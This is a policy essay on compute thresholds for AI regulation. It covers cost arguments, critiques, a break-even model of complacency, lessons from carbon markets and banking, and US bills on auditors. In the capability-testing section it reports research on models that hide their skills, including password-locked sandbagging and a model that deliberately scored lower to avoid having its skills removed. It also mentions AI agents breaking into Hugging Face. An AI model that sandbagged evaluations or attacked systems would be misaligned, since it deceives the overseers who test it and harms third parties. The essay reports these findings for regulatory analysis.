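A compute threshold is a useful filter as long as most of the danger comes from models above it, scrutiny of those models prevents some harm, and people don't become much less careful about the models below it. When governments chose their thresholds, the largest models were also the most likely to be dangerous, but that is less certain now. If a threshold produces little more than paperwork, even slight complacency about the models below it could cause more harm than the threshold prevents.

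### Choosing models before anyone has tested them

A regulator who wants to examine the most dangerous models first has to choose which models to examine before knowing how dangerous they are. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone may have misused the model or stolen it. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so a law can require protection against theft from the first day of training.

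Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. On this view, a developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards the model needs. The developer should be able to drop any early precautions that the tests show are unnecessary. Heim and Koessler would not use compute for most AI rules, since a small model that screens job applicants can discriminate as easily as a large one.

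*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds on grounds of cost. The obvious alternative, testing every model for dangerous capabilities, would be expensive and would mostly confirm that harmless models are harmless.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a reliable test costs $500,000. Testing them all costs $500 million. A threshold that selects 30 models, including seven of the dangerous ones, costs $15 million, or about $2 million for each dangerous model found. Finding the other three would cost another $485 million. If better training methods then let developers build seven of the ten dangerous models below the threshold, the same $15 million finds only three, at $5 million each. A threshold can therefore remain cost-effective even after it starts to miss most dangerous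 models.

The threshold also exempts small companies, although the EU's now exempts fewer of them than it once did. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a training run costs about $7 million at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at California's threshold of 10^26, on assumptions they call optimistic. The price of a given amount of computation had been halving roughly every two years. Well-funded start-ups can therefore reach the EU's threshold, but nearly all of them still fall below California's.

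### Hooker's objections

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds are likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. When she wrote, small models were already beating much larger ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperformed Falcon with 180 billion.

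That example is less striking when measured in compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, Llama 3 8B took 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon took 4 × 10^24. Llama 3 8B had 4 per cent of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute, and it came out seven months later. Still, a compute threshold between the two would have flagged only the weaker model.

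Hooker's more basic objection is that nobody can predict which new abilities a model will have at a given scale. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, but they are much worse at predicting whether it can find flaws in software, and many of them are based on fewer than 100 models. She found no justification for the thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 operations in any of the policies that used them.

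Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

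Compute is also hard to count. Hooker asks whether a developer that trains two models with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each and averages their answers should count the compute of one or both. She also describes a loophole in the rescinded US executive order, which set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer that kept biological sequences just under half of its training data would have faced the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. The biological threshold could also be too strict. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold but seemed no more dangerous than earlier models.

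Governments mostly have to accept the training compute figure that a developer reports. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical check on it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a New York City law on automated hiring tools as a warning about rules that let firms decide whether they are covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers there and found that only 18 had published the required audit. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders couldn't tell. A frontier training run would be harder to conceal, because it takes thousands of chips and often a cloud provider that keeps billing records.

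Heim and Koessler respond that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. If it only decides whom to examine, it can often be wrong and still be useful. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers support well-designed compute thresholds, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to the actual risk.

### How the predictions of 2024 have fared

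Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute because they assumed that later training would stay small. In nearly every case they knew of, later training had added no more than about 14 per cent. Their rule would have excluded about half of the training compute for Grok 4, which was released 14 months after their paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

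They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but for at least one important technique, reinforcement learning, the change was abrupt. Four months after their paper, OpenAI released o1, which gained more over GPT-4o through reinforcement learning than the much larger GPT-4.5 gained through extra pre-training.

Transformer's 2024 article suggested a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need. Epoch estimates that OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold based on that expectation might not have covered GPT-5. The article anticipated this problem and proposed counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or covering any model that matched the capabilities of those above the threshold.

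Hooker's predictions also have a mixed record. She warned that thresholds might become "decorative" because no model in use in mid-2024 exceeded 10^26 FLOP and only a handful would exceed the EU's 10^25. Both counts have since risen, and the EU's threshold now covers dozens of models. But she also predicted false negatives, capable models that escape scrutiny because they fall below a threshold. DeepSeek's V3 was a false negative under the EU's threshold, and many of Anthropic's 2026 models are false negatives under California's if the company's account of its compute is right.

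The evidence since 2024 therefore suggests that compute thresholds are good at identifying companies that build advanced AI, but increasingly poor at identifying which of their models are the most capable. This is a narrower claim than either side made. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) similarly concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but can't govern what happens after training. LawAI, a research institute, warns that a threshold could come to cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones.

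### Does partial coverage earn partial benefit?

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever it is emitted. If a scheme covers 40 per cent of emissions and halves that share, it cuts the total by 20 per cent. The regulator can check the 40 per cent figure, because the measure that decides which plants are covered is closely tied to the harm.

For AI, the share of compute above a threshold may differ greatly from the share of danger above it. If four general models were each trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and a specialised one with 10^25, a threshold of 10^26 would cover 99 per cent of the computation. But it would miss the danger of a model helping someone design a pathogen if only the specialised model could do so.

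The harm could also come from a single model. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a regime may fail if it allows even one "catastrophically dangerous" model, including one that could help build a more dangerous successor. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so anyone can copy one onto an ordinary hard drive. Governments could not be sure of deleting every copy of a published model, whereas the EU was able to cancel surplus carbon allowances years after issuing them.

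Barnett is discussing a ban on training above a threshold, which has to work much better than a trigger for scrutiny. Even so, his argument holds only under certain conditions. If ten dangerous models each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.6 per cent. If a threshold catches four of them and scrutiny halves their risk, the chance falls to 7.7 per cent. The risk falls by about a fifth, as in the carbon example, even though a single model could do all the damage.

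The result is different if each model has a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Halving the risk from four of them then makes almost no difference, because the other six would almost certainly cause one anyway. So partial coverage fails when any dangerous model left uncovered is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The fact that one model could do all the harm is not enough to make partial coverage worthless.

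Some AI harms add up like tonnes of carbon dioxide. Each fraudulent email or biased hiring decision does a little damage, and preventing half of them prevents roughly half the harm. But compute thresholds are badly suited to many of these harms, because small models can also cause them. Transformer concedes this about racial bias and sexual images made without consent. Large models may still account for much of the total harm if most people use them, which is one reason Heim and Koessler give for watching the most capable ones.

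A compute threshold can be useful without catching every dangerous model if it catches the earliest ones. Transformer argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the largest models. A regulator who finds a danger in those models gains time to prepare before smaller developers can reproduce it.

The amount of time depends on how fast training improves. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous skill first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Developers could reproduce it with 10^25 FLOP after about 25 months at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate. Seven months might be enough to warn software companies about a class of vulnerability, but probably not to pass a law.

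### A break-even test

A simple model makes clear what the two sides need to establish. Take all the harm that AI models would cause without a threshold, and let s be the share from models above the line. Scrutiny prevents a share e of that harm. Below the line, people become less careful because nothing has flagged those models, and harm there rises by a share d. The threshold reduces total harm if

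s × e > (1 − s) × d.

Suppose that without a threshold, AI models would cause 100 units of harm, with 40 coming from models above the line (s = 0.4), and that scrutiny prevents half of those 40 (e = 0.5). If complacency raises the 60 units from models below the line by a tenth, it adds 6 units, and total harm falls to 86. If complacency raises them by a third, it adds 20 units and cancels the benefit, and any larger increase makes the threshold worse than having none.

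With s = 0.9, only 10 units of harm come from below the line, and scrutiny prevents 45. Harm below the line would have to rise by 450 per cent before the threshold stopped helping. The table shows how far harm below the line can rise before that happens for different values of s and e, all of which are invented.

| Share of danger above the line (s) | Scrutiny prevents 5% | Scrutiny prevents 20% | Scrutiny prevents 50% |
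|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 3% | 13% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 30% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 45% | 180% | 450% |

The debate has concentrated on s, the share of danger above the threshold, but e, the proportion by which the rule reduces harm there, matters just as much. e should count only harm that companies' voluntary precautions would not have prevented. California's largest developers had mostly published safety frameworks before the law required them, so e may be small there. Publishing American plants' emissions data cut their emissions by 7 or 8 per cent. If public reporting reduced harm above an AI threshold by as much, and 40 per cent of the danger lay above it, a 5 per cent rise in harm below the threshold would cancel the benefit.

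The Hugging Face intrusion shows another way for e to be small, since California's law covered the developer but did not require a report.

At some American power companies, emission rates at unreported plants rose by 25 to 56 per cent, which would be a large value of d. But those plants emitted so little that s was close to 1, and regulators could estimate s by adding up tonnes. For AI, regulators would have to guess s, and it probably falls as training improves unless someone lowers the threshold.

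The value of d could also be negative, because a developer that finds a flaw while testing a large model might fix it in all its models, making the smaller ones safer too. The mathematical model also leaves out the cost of complying, which would matter if the benefit were slight.

### Who relaxes about unflagged AI models?

To measure d, researchers would have to compare how carefully people treat models below a threshold with how carefully they would treat the same models without one. The laws are too recent to allow much comparison, since California's took effect in January 2026 and the European Commission could not fine developers until August. So far, researchers can only examine how particular people have behaved.

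The clearest case of a developer relaxing is OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Days later, the researcher Owain Evans said that GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers substantially more often than GPT-4o after both had been trained further on insecure code. OpenAI published some safety test results for the model the following month.

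The OpenAI case shows how easily a company can treat a label meant to select models for extra scrutiny as a reason to do less for the others. It doesn't show that a legal threshold causes complacency, because no law set the line OpenAI used. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have written a report if the word "frontier" had not been available.

Some developers, however, take precautions that don't depend on compute. OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to its GPT-5 reasoning model because its own rules go by what a model can do, even though it had apparently used less compute on that model than on GPT-4.5. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its Claude models, including any that California's threshold leaves out. Both companies had such policies before California's law existed and have reputations to protect, so a less prominent developer might behave differently.

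Regulators don't seem to have limited themselves to what California's SB 53 covers. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents even though the law did not require the company to report the intrusion. Federal officials have acted without any compute threshold. In *AI #175* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for a few weeks. He complained that the American system was "fully ad hoc" and that the government could now order a model taken down at 90 minutes' notice because of a misunderstanding. The alternative to a crude threshold may be arbitrary decisions of this kind.

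Insurers have shown little interest in model size. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some corporate policies. W. R. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, with no exception for small models.

Buyers can be falsely reassured only if they know which side of the threshold a model falls on, and most developers don't publish their training compute. The EU's AI Act may change this, because it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list will help outsiders check whether the Commission is doing its job, but it will also let sellers advertise that their models are not on it.

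### False assurance in medicine and banking

Medical researchers have tested for false assurance in randomised trials. In a Norwegian trial of bowel cancer screening, some people were invited for a single examination and others were not. Inger Kristin Larsen and colleagues reported in 2007 that, after three years, the invited group had gained more weight and improved their smoking, exercise and diet less than the uninvited group. People may have taken a clear result as proof of good health. After 11 years, the difference in habits remained but was small.

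Over about the same period, bowel cancer deaths were 27 per cent lower in the invited group. Screening therefore caused some complacency but still did much more good than harm, at least for bowel cancer. But e was high because doctors could remove growths they found during the examination. An AI law that requires only a report includes no equivalent way to act on what is found.

Banking is a worse precedent, and one closer to AI regulation, because the regulators themselves relaxed. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest American banking rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve then wrote lighter rules for many of the banks in between. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $210 billion, when it collapsed in March 2023, and the government guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

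The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found that the change had affected supervision as well as removing particular requirements. Supervisors told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting. They had noticed many of the bank's problems but were slow to force it to fix them. When it failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

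The bank's managers were mainly to blame because they had left it badly exposed to rising interest rates. The case also compares a higher threshold with a lower one, so it can't show that having no threshold would have been safer. Even so, supervisors grew more hesitant about banks they already knew were in trouble, and the Federal Reserve's review attributed this partly to the policy of treating those banks more lightly.

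An AI threshold could have the same effect if lawmakers or officials took it as a reason to leave smaller models alone. California's law doesn't currently work that way, because the attorney general can still sue over conduct its reporting rules don't cover. Exempting developers below the threshold from such lawsuits would make complacency in California much more likely.

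## How could AI thresholds be improved in the light of carbon markets?

Evidence from carbon markets most clearly supports two changes to AI thresholds. Regulators should be able to raise or lower the threshold quickly, and AI companies should not choose the people who check them. A lower threshold combined with a test of company size would also help, because it would cover more of the leading developers' models without burdening most start-ups. By early December 2026, American legislators had proposals for parts of each of these changes, but none of the leading proposals combined them.

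### A lower line with a size test

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also pass a size test, which requires annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research and development spending above $1 billion. In October, Politico reported that the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill, which a spokesperson said represented the framework's proposals (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

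David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is too low. He wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

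The size test answers most of this objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that spends $200 million a year on research would have no obligations, even if it trained a model at ten times the compute threshold. Sacks would be right about small firms if the draft bill had dropped the test. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, attributes the test to the June framework, not to the bill.

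He also has a point about "eventually", because more software companies will pass $500 million as AI revenue grows, and some may cross the compute threshold without ever having done a large training run. California's SB 53 adds a developer's fine-tuning to the compute of the original model. If a law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP counted the same way, a company that fine-tuned Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would start from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But a company with $500 million in revenue can afford some paperwork. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1 per cent of its revenue.

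Sacks's figure of 10^27 may also be too high to cover many leading models, if Anthropic is right that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of that.

Sacks and Anthropic both have something to gain. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups. Anthropic would have to obey its own bill, but the bill would override some state laws and let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a judge. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026).

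The closest carbon precedent for adding a revenue test to a compute threshold is Britain's exemption for small emitters, which combined a limit on a plant's capacity with a limit on its emissions. Emissions measured the harm more directly than capacity did, but a company's revenue is no more direct a measure of its models' danger than their training compute is. A revenue test therefore spares small firms without helping to find dangerous models.

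The details of the size test also matter. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, keeps the threshold at 10^26 and sorts developers into three tiers. The table shows how three size tests would treat a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and has no revenue.

| Law or proposal | Compute line | Size test for the heavier duties | Rich laboratory without revenue |
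|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Lighter duties |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Lighter duties |

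*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the FRONTIER Act fixes an earlier draft that would have placed no obligations on such a laboratory. The laboratory would now have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. It still would not need a safety framework or an annual audit, because the bill requires those only of developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. Anthropic's wording would close this gap by requiring revenue or spending, not both.

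Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, according to Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026). Liability needs no threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by training a slightly smaller model. Carbon policy offers little guidance here, because nobody can trace a flood to one power station's emissions, whereas Hugging Face could name the company whose models attacked it. But liability pays out after the harm, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

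### Rules for developers instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, that laws should target companies instead of models. A company that spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would have legal duties covering its whole business, regardless of the size of any one model.

Britain's emissions reporting, which covers companies instead of plants, works this way and gives them no reason to shift pollution to small plants.

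The AI proposals cover only some of a developer's models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework would have to cover each of its "frontier models", those above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic is one of the largest developers, and if its account of its compute is right, the bill would leave out most of the models it trained in 2026. Anthropic's own framework is broader. It would require a developer to publish a risk report every six months covering all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses only internally.

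The comparison with Britain fails in one respect, because tonnes from different plants can be added into a company total but the dangers of different models cannot. A developer-wide rule can instead govern conduct, such as how a company protects its models from theft, monitors them during testing and reports accidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for examining the whole organisation, since a model can cause harm without being released to the public. For example, one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

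Spending also has an advantage as a trigger because a company's suppliers and banks keep records of it, much as a coal supplier keeps records of a power plant's fuel. The FRONTIER Act closes two loopholes by counting development spending however accountants classify it and by adding up the figures of companies under common control, as the EU adds up the boilers on one site.

A developer-wide rule would still not cover a small laboratory that builds one dangerous specialised model, so a regulator also needs a way to examine the model itself.

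### Capability tests as the trigger

Anthropic's framework allows for a later threshold based on what models can do, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The US government has already begun to use capability tests. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before their wider release, according to Cravath (2026). A confidential benchmark determines which models the request covers, and compliance is voluntary.

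A law could use training compute to select models for testing, and the test results to decide their developers' duties. American factories already do something similar when they estimate their emissions roughly from fuel use, and measure them more accurately only if the estimate is above the reporting cut-off. But the factory is measuring emissions both times, while an AI test measures something other than compute, and its result depends heavily on who runs it and how.

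Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2 per cent of attempts, and the law applies to models that are more likely than not to succeed. The model's chance of at least one success is 18 per cent in ten attempts and 87 per cent in 100. Whether the law applies therefore depends on how much computation the tester buys. European car makers exploited similar freedom in their laboratory tests.

Developers could also hide a skill. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can train a model to fail questions on dangerous subjects unless the user enters a password. A model might even hide a skill without being told to. In tests that Apollo Research published in December 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet normally solved 99 per cent of a set of multiplication problems, but it solved 34 per cent after reading in a document that a score above 50 per cent would lead to the removal of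 its arithmetic skills.

Tests are therefore easier to game than a count of operations, which a developer could falsify only by contradicting its electricity and cloud bills. But developers don't always want a low score. A company that sells a coding assistant can't easily hide the assistant's skill at finding software flaws, because customers are paying for much the same skill. A developer can more easily suppress a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen during a test without losing sales, so a regulator should trust a low score on that kind of test less.

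Keeping the benchmark confidential stops developers from training on the questions, but it also stops outsiders from checking the government's decisions. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports federal AI rules, complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing the skill it tests and the score that triggers duties while keeping the questions secret. The Gujarat trial was similar in that the legal pollution limit was public but nobody knew which readings the engineers would repeat.

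### Who can move the line, and how fast

LawAI warned in its comments on California's draft policy report that legislators tend to leave out ways of updating a threshold unless somebody pushes for them. California's law provides only for annual recommendations to the legislature, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold or designate a model below it without new legislation.

Carbon markets show the harm done by slow correction. The EU took until 2019 to start withdrawing the surplus allowances that firms had banked by 2013, and until 2023 to start cancelling them. A six-year delay would be worse for an AI threshold, because the compute needed for a given capability falls quickly. If it halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 500 in six years, and at the slowest rate in Epoch's range it still falls by a factor of 35. An official who reviewed the threshold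 every year would only have to correct for a factor of about three, but a legislature that acts every few years could not keep up.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider improvements in training methods, even though these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The one-way rule protects small firms from a regulator that keeps extending its reach, but the bill's revenue and spending tests already give them much of that protection. Congress could therefore let the official lower the compute threshold as well as raise it, at little risk to start-ups.

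The EU carbon market's emissions cap falls every year without a vote. An AI law could likewise lower its compute threshold by a fixed percentage each year unless the regulator gave reasons not to.

Copying the Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts the supply of allowances by formula, would be harder. The formula relies on the Commission's count of allowances in circulation, and nobody has a comparable count of dangerous models below a compute line. A regulator could begin to estimate that number by testing a random sample of models below the line each year. If 2 per cent of the sample showed dangerous skills one year and 10 per cent the next, the regulator would have a reason to lower the line. Researchers would also have data from both sides of the cut-off, which the American emissions programme mostly lacks.

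Flexible powers can also weaken a rule, as happened in 2026 when EU lawmakers agreed to cancel fewer allowances. The same powers let officials punish a company they dislike. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria each year, with procedural and judicial safeguards against overreach. Published reasons and a right of appeal would slow the regulator somewhat, but much less than waiting for a new statute would.

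### Who picks and pays the evaluators

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

The record of paid auditors suggests that this condition would achieve little. The polluting plants in Gujarat didn't need a contract that rewarded favourable readings, because they could hire a different auditor next time. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described a milder form of this problem to a California Senate hearing. According to CalMatters, he said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs".

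Evaluators also depend on developers for resources. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR would have struggled to do the work without OpenAI's help, though this doesn't show that its findings were biased.

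Anthropic's June framework was stronger on this point than its bill. It suggested paying evaluators from a common industry fund, rating them on the rigour of their work and assigning the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the bill did not require evaluators to hold a government licence, and predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". He also found that the bill improved on the FRONTIER Act, for example through continuous employment of auditors and better access to information. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects this and other criticism. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, saying that the company was still considering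 how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

The FRONTIER Act has developers hire their own auditors, but it comes closer to the reform that worked in Gujarat. The government would license the organisations that assess the largest developers. An organisation could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Losing a licence is a harsher incentive for accuracy than Gujarat's extra pay, but it takes effect only after someone discovers the failure.

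California's expert panel went furthest. It recommended licensing auditors and that the state consider assigning them to companies. But it also proposed financing a public computing centre with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, which would make thorough audits more expensive and could work against its other recommendations. Underpaid audits were part of the problem in Gujarat. A levy on training compute or revenue would raise the same money without discouraging thorough audits.

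The Gujarat reform can't simply be copied for AI, because it relied on engineers being able to repeat a measurement and see who was right. Government testers could repeat part of an AI evaluation, such as a score on a fixed set of tasks or a compute total from billing records, but they have no instrument for checking an evaluator's opinion that the remaining risk is acceptable. Randomly assigning evaluators also requires a pool of qualified firms, and AI has few.

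### What California and Congress have before them

California published its panel's recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's training and use, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News. It could also limit the use of AI to design more capable AI.

Developers would also have to disclose how much computation they use to automate AI development. This new metric would be weaker than training compute in one respect. Billing records show how many chips a company used, but the company would decide which computation counted as automation.

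Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Newsom has already signed SB 813, which requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and has told agencies to speed this up.

Congress had passed no comparable law. Besides the House's FRONTIER Act, there was a bill on catastrophic AI risks that senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had drafted by October, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

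Much of the argument concerns whether a federal law should override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's proposal specifies the override in far more detail than its measurement methods and threshold definitions. Europe's experience seems to favour central rules, because a single carbon cap stopped governments competing to be generous to their own industries. But American states have been stricter than the federal government on AI, so a weak federal law that overrode theirs would loosen the rules.

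On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. His proposal includes mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, which addresses part of Bullock's criticism of the October draft. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic itself plans to try a 14-day wait.

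Heavier duties like these could make a threshold less effective by giving developers more reason to avoid it. Developers have had little reason to stay under 10^26 FLOP because the duties above it are mostly reports. If a compulsory wait cost a developer $5 million a day, 60 days would cost $300 million, nearly twice the price of renting the chips for a training run of that size. Nobody has been caught avoiding the threshold so far, but avoiding it could then become worthwhile, so regulators would need an independent check on training compute before such duties took effect.
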